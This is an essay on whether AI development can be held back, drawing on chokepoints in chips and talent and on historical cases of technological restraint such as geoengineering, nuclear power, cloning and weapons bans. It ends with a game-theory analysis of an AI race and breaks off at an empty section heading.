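Chip production is much more concentrated than AI development. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones that AI companies buy. Google designs its own, but TSMC manufactures those as well.

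If a technology needs several suppliers that nobody can replace, any one of them can stop it by refusing. With three such suppliers who each independently refuse with probability 0.1, the chance that production stops is 27%. Bostrom and colleagues call actors in this position spoilers, and they are the first place to look for a small number of decisions that could change the course of AI.

A supplier's refusal would still take effect slowly. AI companies would keep the chips they already own, and TSMC would keep its machines, though it would need ASML's help to maintain them. Suppliers would also lose a great deal of money by refusing, and I see no reason to expect them to act more ethically than their customers. Governments are more likely to block sales. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers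 had built a prototype of such a machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. A chokepoint gives people a strong reason to find a way around it, so it may last for years without being permanent.

Talent is harder to assess. If Drago is right that very few people can advance the frontier, e_s is low and each refusal should have a large effect. But Meta's reported billion-dollar offer suggests that companies will barely cut their demand when researchers become more expensive, so e_d is low too. With e_s at 0.2 and e_d at 0.1, the industry would lose only a third of the work that people withdrew, because companies would raise pay enough to replace the rest. High salaries are therefore good evidence that researchers are scarce, but much weaker evidence that a few resignations would slow the industry.

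The companies may also come to need fewer researchers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work, so the figure may overstate the change. If it is even roughly right, researchers have more bargaining power now than they are likely to have later, and those who wait for some future danger before refusing may have less influence by then.

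Finally, some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and nobody can take it back. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, using a broader measure, it estimated that they were about three months behind. In September 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi said its newest open model had scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of two other Chinese models. That is well below Claude Opus 5.5's 58, though a gap in points doesn't translate reliably into months.

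If every closed developer stopped, the makers of open models might catch up with today's best models in about a year. Going beyond them would probably take longer than it would have taken the leaders, because the open developers would have less money and nobody ahead of them to copy. A few refusals in 2026 could plausibly delay the next generation of models, especially if leading developers or chip suppliers refused, but they would do very little to stop other people from having a model as capable as today's in 2030.

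## Have societies held back technologies that would have paid?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which somebody seemed to have a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on other people. Such cases are harder to find than technologies that people dropped because few wanted them. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises three that Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

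AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collected candidate cases by brainstorming and asking around, then picked promising ones. Its cases can therefore show that restraint happens, but not how often.

### Cooling the planet

Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) examines the best-known kind of geoengineering, in which aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. It puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly from avoiding damage caused by global warming. Indirect costs, such as lower solar power output and possibly slower crop growth, might add as much as $100 billion a year. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest costs, the benefit would be about nine times the cost.

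No single actor would gain nearly that much. Heninger estimates that a large country would see a net gain on the order of $10 billion a year, compared with its existing climate policies. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies make $10–25 billion a year in profit and could perhaps afford to protect their business this way, but they would risk a public backlash and the loss of important markets.

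Scientists first held geoengineering back by not writing about it. Until 2006 the subject was taboo, and journals published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, published an article that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 there were more than fifty papers a year. Experiments were harder to start. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and they write the reports that government funders rely on. Environmental groups, often together with indigenous groups, campaigned against proposed outdoor tests. Harvard researchers planned to release a small amount of material from a balloon, but they called off a preliminary flight in Sweden in 2021 after the Saami Council objected, and the university ended the project in 2024.

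Korzekwa points out that the argument for this policy is partly circular. Opponents say that nobody has shown the experiments to be safe, but that is because opponents stopped them. Governments then decline to deploy the untested technology.

Opposition has since weakened but not disappeared. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) reports that by July 2025 advocates were increasingly presenting these technologies as a possible emergency remedy. The Royal Society found robust evidence that coordinated deployment could lower average temperatures, according to CleanTechnica's *Royal Society Report Geoengineering Is a Really Bad Idea* (2025), which quotes the finding but opposes geoengineering. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, announced about £57 million for the field in 2025, including money for small outdoor experiments. It also funds research on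 how to govern the technology, including some of the research time for Möller and Young's *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*. Stardust, a private company, raised $60 million in 2025.

*Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that more than forty experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous. Florida banned geoengineering that year. CleanTechnica (June 2026) was still quoting scientists who feared uncoordinated injections without a system of governance.

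Nobody has yet deployed stratospheric aerosols on a scale that would change the climate. This doesn't surprise Korzekwa, because the particles would work within months and the worst harm from warming is still to come, so governments lose little by waiting. He finds the lack of research harder to explain. Geoengineering is good evidence that a scientific community can delay a field for decades, but governments haven't yet faced the strongest pressure to use it.

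### Nuclear power

Several countries held back nuclear power after it was invented. They had the money and the engineers to build reactors, but decided against them or made them too expensive. France, by contrast, gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. The US has fewer than a hundred reactors today, although its Atomic Energy Commission planned in the 1960s for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, according to *The axis of US decline*.

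American opponents of nuclear power rarely won national votes. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, and opponents built national organisations from such campaigns. Regulators then kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger doesn't know whether activists intended this or whether the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built reactors.

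He estimates what it cost in a few steps. American nuclear electricity costs around $150 per megawatt-hour on one standard estimate, and construction accounts for about 80% of that. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter of the American price. At Korean prices, the cost would be

150 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = $60 per megawatt-hour.

Coal power costs $70–160 per megawatt-hour on the same estimates. Heninger assumes that nuclear power would save $20 per megawatt-hour and considers moving a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear. This would save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year.

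Voters and politicians acted more directly in Europe. Italy held a referendum on nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in a referendum after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Germany also decided to give up nuclear power after Fukushima. A study of the closure of half its plants found $3.4 billion a year in extra operating and climate costs and 1,100 additional deaths a year, compared with $0.2 billion saved on waste and the risk of accidents.

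Barnett and colleagues answer that a technology is easy to restrain when substitutes work about as well for nearly the same price, and that people without reactors can burn coal, oil or gas. Heninger's own figures partly support them. He found that switching from natural gas to nuclear would save Americans hardly any money, and between 2010 and 2022 power companies replaced a lot of coal with gas. But the substitutes were much worse for public health. By the same method, generating a fifth of American electricity would cause about 20 deaths a year using reactors and about 2,000 using gas. Countries were willing to accept those deaths, but utilities would not have earned anything by preventing them.

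The high price of reactors is also partly a result of building so few. Manufacturers usually get better at making a thing as they make more of it. If C₁ is the cost of the first unit, the cost after x units is often close to

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b),

where b measures how fast they learn. Each doubling of x then cuts the cost by the same fraction. If that fraction is 20%, an industry that builds eight times as many plants pays about half as much for each. Korzekwa says that reactors followed a curve like this until about 1970, after which costs rose, and he blames regulation and public opposition for much of the change. They can't be the whole explanation, because costs also went up in France, though more slowly.

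Skills also decay when production stops. Maas describes in *Technically Lost* how engineers who wanted to revive the F-1 moon rocket engine in 2013 had to redesign almost all of it, even though they had the original blueprints. A determinist who says that a country gave up a technology because it was uneconomic may therefore have cause and effect partly reversed.

The nuclear industry has recovered somewhat since Heninger wrote. Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023 and Taiwan followed in May 2025, but Belgium repealed its phase-out law that month. *Museletter 398* (Heinberg, 2026) links to reports of record nuclear generation worldwide in 2025 and to a May 2025 White House order to reform the US nuclear regulator.

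Much of the new American demand for nuclear power comes from AI companies. Guerra and Khlaaf report that these companies want an additional five to fifty gigawatts by 2028. Constellation Energy plans to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of a partial meltdown in 1979, and to sell all of its electricity to Microsoft, according to C3 News Magazine. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the revival serves AI almost exclusively and that the government is discarding Cold War safety limits in the name of a race with China.

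This counts against treating nuclear power as proof that restraint lasts. Americans put up with expensive reactors for forty years, when the savings from cheap ones would have been spread across millions of electricity bills. The government moved to loosen the rules when a few very rich companies wanted the power for themselves.

### Infecting volunteers to test a vaccine

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it to thousands of people and waiting to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of vaccinated volunteers, which can show sooner whether the vaccine works. Researchers proposed such trials for Covid-19 in March 2020, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials.

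Korzekwa thinks challenge trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. A study described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* estimated that they would have saved one to eight months, and 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life. If each death prevented saved ten years of life, that is 72,000 to 576,000 people. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values the loss at $1–10 trillion.

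Some experts doubt that challenge trials would have saved any time. An ethicist named London argues in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs* that researchers would still have needed a large conventional trial, because a vaccine has to be safe for old and sick people, whom no one would infect deliberately. If he is right, the estimates above are far too high.

No law forbade the trials outright, but researchers who experiment on people in the United States generally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of studies. Congress set up this system in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors at Tuskegee had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa argues that such bodies are cautious because people blame them when an approved study goes wrong and barely notice when it goes well.

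Suppose a trial has a probability p of going wrong. If it does, it causes harm H, and otherwise it brings a benefit G. Society gains on average if

(1 − p)·G > p·H.

A board member who expects credit k for a success and blame b for a failure is better off approving only if

(1 − p)·k > p·b.

If k is close to zero, she has a reason to refuse almost any risky trial, even when G is in the trillions. She is following an incentive, but other people designed it. Legislators can create one like it wherever they want caution, and Korzekwa suggests studying review boards as a model for AI safety. But a board like this will block good projects along with bad ones.

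Drug companies had their own reasons to comply. Korzekwa thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators and medical ethics, it might have lost its standing among doctors and possibly gone out of business.

Challenge trials remain rare but respectable. Researchers ran at least sixty between 1970 and 2018. In December 2025 Josh Morrison, who founded an organisation that promotes them, described his own recent infection in *Why I Chose to Get E. Coli*. Ethicists are still working out how much risk volunteers may accept, a question Nord-Bronzyk, Young and colleagues discuss in *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*. In this case restraint delayed the use of a method by about a year, and the vaccines arrived anyway.

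### Who would have received the money?

Korzekwa's main doubt about all three cases is that it is hard to tell who had an incentive to pursue the technology, because a technology can be worth a trillion dollars to the world without making anyone rich.

Let B be the total benefit of a technology and s the share of it that a particular actor can capture. The actor pays a cost C for going ahead and expects a penalty P, such as a fine or a ruined reputation. It has a material incentive to proceed if

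s·B > C + P.

By Heninger's figures for geoengineering, an actor who faced no penalty would break even by capturing between 0.01% and 1% of the benefit. Several countries would surely capture more than 1%. A country that received a tenth of the world's benefit would gain at least $100 billion a year by mid-century, ten times Heninger's estimate for a large country. He based that estimate on what governments now spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. Politicians decide based on the gains they can see, and most of the gains from geoengineering would arrive long after they have left office.

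Pfizer's share of the benefit from an earlier vaccine was probably small as well, because the company could expect to sell most of the same doses two months later. An American utility with cheap reactors would have kept some of the savings on fuel but been paid nothing for the lives saved.

Korzekwa leaves open whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was near the lower figure, the cases are strong evidence that societies will forgo enormous public benefits, but much weaker evidence that people will refuse to enrich themselves, which is what the inevitability argument mostly depends on. Public benefits still matter, though, because governments spend money to obtain them. They subsidise solar panels and obesity research, for instance, and a health ministry has good reason to want a vaccine early.

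AI differs from all three because its developers can charge for it. Korzekwa expects its value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, though he is unsure how it compares with drugs. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than they did with reactors, because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Both considerations make s·B larger for AI, so a government would have to make P larger too to achieve the same restraint.

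### The clone that nobody made

In 1996 scientists in Edinburgh cloned a sheep named Dolly from a cell of an adult sheep. Many people assumed that a human would be next. President Clinton stopped federal funding for human cloning research, and other governments took similar steps.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, reviewed the predictions that *WIRED* magazine printed over the next few years. In 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a person, wrote in the magazine, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." The February 2001 cover predicted that someone would clone a human within twelve months. The issue quoted the president of a biotechnology company, who had no doubt that somebody was already doing it. His company lost a patent dispute in 2003 and closed.

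These writers imagined a rogue genius with a rich client. Karpf thinks they misunderstood how science works. Dolly was the one success in 277 attempts, so cloning a human would have required a team, a laboratory and years of funding. University researchers would have had to lie to their review board and falsify their annual reports. The university could have fired all of them, tenured or not, and the junior members would never have found another post. Private investors seldom pay for basic research with uncertain results. Meanwhile, biologists found more promising work in gene editing and gene therapy.

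Researchers have since cloned human embryos but destroyed them at an early stage, as Humanize's *Harvesting Clones to Live Forever Would Be Monstrous* (2023) notes while arguing against going further. In 2018 a Chinese team announced the birth of two cloned monkeys, which suggests that there is no fundamental obstacle to cloning primates. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned human child.

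Barnett and colleagues argue that one generation is too short a test because cloning would take decades or even centuries to bring a competitive advantage. They have a point about governments and employers. A country that cloned its best engineers would wait about twenty-five years for the clones to start work, and they might choose other careers. At an interest rate of 7%, a million dollars received in twenty-five years is worth about $184,000 today.

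The reply works less well for a human cloning clinic, which could have charged its customers immediately. The 2001 *WIRED* article described a grieving father who wanted his dead son back, and ViaGen charges about $50,000 to clone a dog, so there is clearly a market for copies of the dead. But cloning children would likely have caused miscarriages and deformities, leading to lawsuits and perhaps prison, and most infertile couples had better options in ordinary fertility treatment. Law, professional ethics and technical difficulty all discouraged human cloning, and no one can say which was decisive.

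In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, against the rules of his profession. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Gene editing is much easier than cloning, and he needed only a small team. His case fits the earlier calculation about independent builders, in which a rule that almost everyone obeys still fails if enough people are able to break it. But no industry followed him, and a few edited children have not changed society. A ban on the wide use of a technology can survive an occasional violation, but one violation may be enough to defeat a ban on building a dangerous machine.

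The failed predictions show that cloning was not inevitable within a few years, but they are weaker evidence about technologies that would make their owners powerful within a year or two.

### A list of 160 candidates

A handful of cases can always look cherry-picked. Matthijs Maas has tried to collect as many as possible, and describes a list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. Maas says that many still need much more investigation.

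Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) discusses some of the technologies that societies delayed or abandoned. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network. The United States put about half a billion copper needles into orbit to secure its radio communications, then abandoned the project. Many of the other cases are weapons.

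Only some of these cases count as restraint. Nobody refused to invent the flying shuttle, and the people who left the sawmills alone were following their incentives but had bad information.

Electric cars show how hard it can be to establish why a technology lost out. They sold well in the United States around 1900 but then lost to petrol cars. Maas attributes this to taste, arguing that buyers came to see petrol engines as more masculine and better suited to touring. A simpler explanation is that the batteries were poor. Their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and electric cars became popular again. The two explanations overlap, because people thought of electric cars as women's cars partly because of their short range. But buyers who wanted to drive a long way for any reason would have chosen petrol, so this is a weak example of culture overruling economics.

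The same objection applies to much of the list. Engineers abandon most ideas because they cost too much or don't work. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and Maas mentions both reasons for their abandonment.

He acknowledges this difficulty but points out a bias in the other direction. People remember the dangerous technologies that were built better than the ones that were abandoned. Historians also tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked, even if the people in charge stopped it for other reasons. This is plausible, so the small number of famous cases shouldn't be taken as the total.

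A longer list would still not give a rate of success, because nobody has counted the attempts. Suppose careful research confirmed forty of the 160 cases. The success rate would be 80% if people had seriously tried to hold back fifty profitable technologies, but only 1% if they had tried with four thousand.

Maas doesn't claim that his list makes restraint on AI likely. His Verfassungsblog essay names features that helped restraint in the past: a long and uncertain path to the finished product with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in control, and public aversion. He thinks AI has these features to a lesser degree or not at all. The first seems especially important, because AI companies sell each model while they work on the next, whereas a government could cancel a hovertrain before it had carried a paying passenger.

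Abandoning an established technology is even harder, but it happens. Koretsky, a researcher interviewed by Maastricht University (2019), cites ozone-depleting aerosols, the pesticide DDT and wartime weather modification, all of which people now use far less. Manufacturers had other propellants and pesticides to sell, so the objection about substitutes also applies to the first two examples.

### Mirror-image bacteria

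In the most recent case, scientists asked one another to stop before the technology existed. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. In principle, biologists could make a bacterium with all of these reversed.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article in *Science*. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. The scientists thought it would take at least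 a decade to create one. They recommended that nobody try and that funders not support attempts, unless new evidence shows it to be safe.

Adamala gave up her own work towards a mirror cell. She and her colleagues were renouncing research that could have made their careers. The commercial loss is harder to estimate. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs, because the body's enzymes break them down slowly, and a mirror bacterium could manufacture them cheaply. But chemists can already make small mirror molecules without living cells, and Adamala and her colleagues wanted that work to continue.

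Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the danger of mirror bacteria, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Few researchers now argue for making the bacteria, but researchers disagree about which steps towards them should be off limits. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would be very useful for producing drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some want to rule it out, while others think this would mean giving up good medicine to avoid a distant risk. Because a company could make money from a mirror ribosome, that dispute will be a better test of restraint than the bacteria.

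A determinist can fairly say that refusing to build a germ that could kill its maker requires no sacrifice of self-interest, because nobody would gain from releasing it. The timing also helped, since Korzekwa found that scientists have the most influence over a technology when it is very young, and in 2024 there was no mirror-life industry with investors and thousands of employees. He doubts that a taboo could work the same way in AI, where many people have already invested their careers. The agreement is also less than two years old, and it will need to hold in the 2040s, when more laboratories will be able to make a mirror cell and the work may be easy.

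The table sets the five main cases beside the explanation that a determinist would give for each.

| Technology | Size and owner of the gain | What held it back | How long | The determinist's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric aerosols | $1–10 trillion a year for the world by mid-century; perhaps $10 billion for a large country | Scientists' taboo, lack of funding, campaigns against experiments | Decades; research now growing | The worst damage from warming is still to come, so waiting is cheap |
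| Nuclear power | About $16 billion a year in the United States if it replaced coal, spread over many customers; thousands of lives | Regulation in the United States; referendums and political decisions in Italy and Germany | Since the 1970s in the United States and 1987 in Italy; now partly reversing | Coal and gas were close substitutes |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Up to trillions of dollars, nearly all for the public; little for vaccine makers | Review boards and medical ethics | About a year | Ordinary trials produced the vaccines anyway |
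| Human cloning | Fees for clinics; no reliable estimate | Funding bans, laws, career penalties, technical difficulty | Since 1997 | The competitive advantage would take decades to arrive |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Cheaper drugs for manufacturers, prestige for scientists; no reliable estimate | An appeal by the scientists closest to the work | Since December 2024 | It is not yet possible, and it would endanger its maker |

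## Does restraint fail when rivals stand to gain quickly?

Barnett and colleagues could accept every case in that table because they claim only that bans fail when a technology offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage and has no close substitute. They regard nuclear weapons as the true test and also cite the printing press, British industrial machinery and strong encryption as examples.

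### How competition works on states that abstain

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a mechanism that would explain this, which he calls "military–economic adaptationism". Societies adopt different technologies for many reasons, including religion and taste. Some of those technologies make a society richer or better at fighting. The societies that have them conquer or outgrow some of the others, and the rest copy them. Eventually, nearly every surviving society uses these technologies, even if most would have preferred a world without them.

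Japan is a good example of a country that changed course under foreign competition. Its armies used guns on a large scale in the sixteenth century, but under the Tokugawa shoguns, who took power in 1603, it made few of them and kept most foreigners out. Historians disagree about whether the shoguns meant to suppress guns or had little use for them in peacetime. Either way, no rival took advantage for two and a half centuries. Then American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1905 Japan had a modern navy that destroyed a Russian fleet.

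Conquest has hardly ever eliminated a recognised state since 1945, so competition now changes how states behave much more often than it removes them. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion. If they are right, technologies spread largely because leaders fear what other countries will do with them. Those fears can be mistaken, and leaders can sometimes reassure each other.

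Roland (2020), in *Is military technology deterministic?*, concludes that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. That is a fair objection to the word, but Dafoe's mechanism requires only that competition make abstention rare, not impossible.

Like selection among companies, however, this mechanism has no effect until somebody goes first. It explains well why a technology spreads once one power has it, but it is a much weaker reason to think that all the powers able to build the technology could never jointly decide not to.

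### Nuclear weapons

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States exploded an atomic bomb less than seven years later, in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Barnett and colleagues say that the bomb's enormous power helps explain why many countries developed it despite international efforts to limit its spread.

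Only nine of the world's more than 190 countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Around thirty have at some point explored the idea of acquiring them. Sweden had an advanced programme and gave it up in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and told the world in 1993.

Most of these countries had self-interested reasons to go without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, which partly substituted for weapons of their own, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes. South Africa faced less danger once Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet Union was in decline, and its white government may not have wanted to leave bombs to its successor.

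Still, under Dafoe's mechanism, abstainers should disappear or change their minds, and most have done neither. Ukraine is the most worrying exception. In the 1990s it sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia, which invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Moscow had kept control of those warheads, so it is unclear how much they would have protected Ukraine, but other governments have noticed what happened.

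Nuclear weapons are therefore evidence that somebody will build a decisive weapon, but not that everybody will. With superintelligence, the first one built may matter most, which would make 1945 more relevant than the decades of successful arms control that followed. But nobody had tried to organise a joint refusal before 1945. The Americans built the bomb during a world war because they feared that Germany was ahead, when Germany was in fact far from having one. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it already had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, and the talks failed.

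### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States had developed and tested for more than twenty years. The country destroyed its stocks without waiting for a treaty. A convention banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

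Anyone who expects a rival to cheat on an AI treaty can cite the Soviet cheating as evidence. But the United States suspected it for years and did not go back to making the weapons, and there is no sign that it lost influence as a result.

Biological weapons were a poor fit for the United States. They act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that cheap biological weapons would help weak countries against strong ones. The American decision to give them up therefore doesn't refute the claim that restraint fails when rivals stand to gain quickly, because these weapons never offered an overwhelming advantage. It does show that a government can keep to a ban for decades while its main rival breaks it, provided the rival gains little by cheating.

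The convention has no inspection system. Negotiators spent years drafting one, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing among other things that inspectors might learn commercial and defence secrets.

### Machinery and encryption

Britain banned the export of various textile machines and tools during the eighteenth century, although Barnett and colleagues date the ban on exporting industrial machinery to the early nineteenth. Parliament also tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating, and it repealed the last of the machinery restrictions in 1843.

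People got round Britain's legal restrictions on exporting textile technology. Samuel Slater, who had managed work in an English cotton mill, memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines and sailed to New York in 1789. By the end of 1790 he was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island, about twenty-one years after Arkwright's patent. Nobody knows how much of that gap was due to the law and how much to a shortage of American mechanics.

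American encryption controls also failed, though less quickly than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Until the 1990s the government classified strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, that soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. In 1993 it promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while keeping a key for the police, but a researcher found a flaw in it and hardly anyone bought it. Supporters of PGP printed its code as a book, which they could legally export, and scanned it in Europe. The government lifted most of the export limits in January 2000.

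Britain wanted its own mills to keep using the machines, and the American government used strong encryption itself. Both were trying to keep other people from getting a technology they already had, which is not restraint in the sense used so far. The Catholic monarchies that licensed printers were also dealing with presses already in use. Barnett and colleagues are right that such efforts tend to fail when one emigrant can carry the knowledge in his head or anyone can copy the program for free. This applies closely to AI models whose weights a developer has published, but much less to training a new frontier model, which takes a huge data centre that cannot be smuggled abroad.

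### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's ban on the slave trade is the best evidence that a state will accept large losses while its rivals carry on, although the case does not involve technology. In 1807 Britain was the leading slave-trading nation, and its Caribbean colonies sold sugar that enslaved people grew. Parliament banned the trade that year, although merchants from Portugal, Spain and elsewhere were ready to take it over. The navy then spent six decades trying to stop those merchants.

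In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in its sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, and nearly 2% of its national income each year. Much of the economic loss came from trade that went to competitors who still bought slaves. They attribute the policy largely to religious reformers, whose support governments needed when Parliament was closely divided.

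The abolition of the slave trade counts against the view that states always follow material incentives. The reformers were a minority, like the followers of Francis of Assisi, but they could change the law for the whole country, so they didn't have to persuade each slave trader to give up his profits.

Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that restraint fails when rivals stand to gain quickly. Traders shipped around three million more people from Africa after 1807, so the trade did not end when its largest participant withdrew. Britain ended it through a campaign that few countries could have carried out, with treaties, bribes and force, including naval raids in Brazilian harbours in 1850.

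A country can also survive this kind of cost. If an economy grows by 2% a year, losing 2% of its income every year keeps it about one year behind where it would have been. A country that refused AI while its rival's growth rose to 20% a year would fall further behind every year. Britain's example shows that voters can make a great power give up a steady share of its income, but it gives much less reason to think they could make it accept falling behind without limit.

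### Can anything refute the narrower claim?

Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of making their position impossible to refute. He points out that they first say technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, then limit this claim to technologies with a decisive advantage. If people hold back a technology, determinists can conclude that its advantage was not decisive. He objects that they judge a technology's usefulness by whether and when people developed it.

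It is reasonable for Barnett and colleagues to narrow their claim, and the limits they set are sensible. A cheap substitute does make a ban easier to keep. But Drago is right to the extent that they don't specify how large an advantage has to be, how soon it has to arrive or how good a substitute has to be, so they can always adjust these thresholds after seeing what happened.

The fault is easy to repair. Someone only has to fix the terms before looking at the cases. For instance, the narrower claim would be false if a technology met all of these conditions:

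- Officials or experts in at least two rival powers wrote at the time that it would give whoever had it a very large military or economic lead within five years.
- Nothing else did the same job for less than twice the price.
- At least two of the rivals could have built it within ten years.
- Nobody built it in the twenty-five years after that.

The numbers are arbitrary, and a determinist may prefer others, but she has to choose them in advance.

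None of the cases so far meets all four conditions, so none refutes the claim, but they also provide very little support for it as a general law. The printing press, the spinning machines and the encryption software already existed when governments tried to control them. Biological weapons were not decisive. The atomic bomb is the one clear case, but it is a single wartime example, and no government had tried to prevent its invention.

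We can apply the same conditions to AI before anyone knows the result. Suppose the United States and China both declared superintelligence decisive, agreed not to build it although they could, and kept the agreement for twenty-five years. The narrower claim would then be false. If instead one of them secretly built it after three years, the claim would have passed a hard test. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, we would learn nothing about the claim.

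### When refraining is the best reply

Whether such an agreement could last depends on what each side expects to gain by breaking it. Suppose two powers must each decide whether to build a powerful AI system, with these payoffs (the first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's):

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. Building is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who say "if we don't build it, China will" usually have something like it in mind.

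Now suppose that if either side builds, there is a probability *d* of a disaster that lowers both sides' payoffs by 10. This reduces both expected payoffs by 10*d* in every cell except the one where both refrain. If A expects B to refrain, A gets 3 by refraining and an average of 4 − 10*d* by building, so refraining is better once *d* is above 0.1. If A expects B to build, A averages −10*d* by refraining and 1 − 10*d* by building, so it still builds, because it faces the same risk of disaster either way.

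Once *d* is above 0.1, then, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. How confident does it have to be? If A thinks that B will refrain with probability *q*, refraining is worth 3*q* − 10*d*(1 − *q*) to A, and building is worth 3*q* + 1 − 10*d*. Refraining is better when

*q* > 1/(10*d*).

It is easier to agree not to build a technology when it is more dangerous. If *d* is 15%, A has to be more than 67% sure of B, but if *d* is 50%, A only has to be more than 20% sure.

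This assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each builder brought an independent risk of disaster, building in reply to a rival would raise the total risk. With these payoffs, once *d* passed about 11%, refraining would be the best choice whatever the other side did, unless disaster was already close to certain.

### Cutting corners to win

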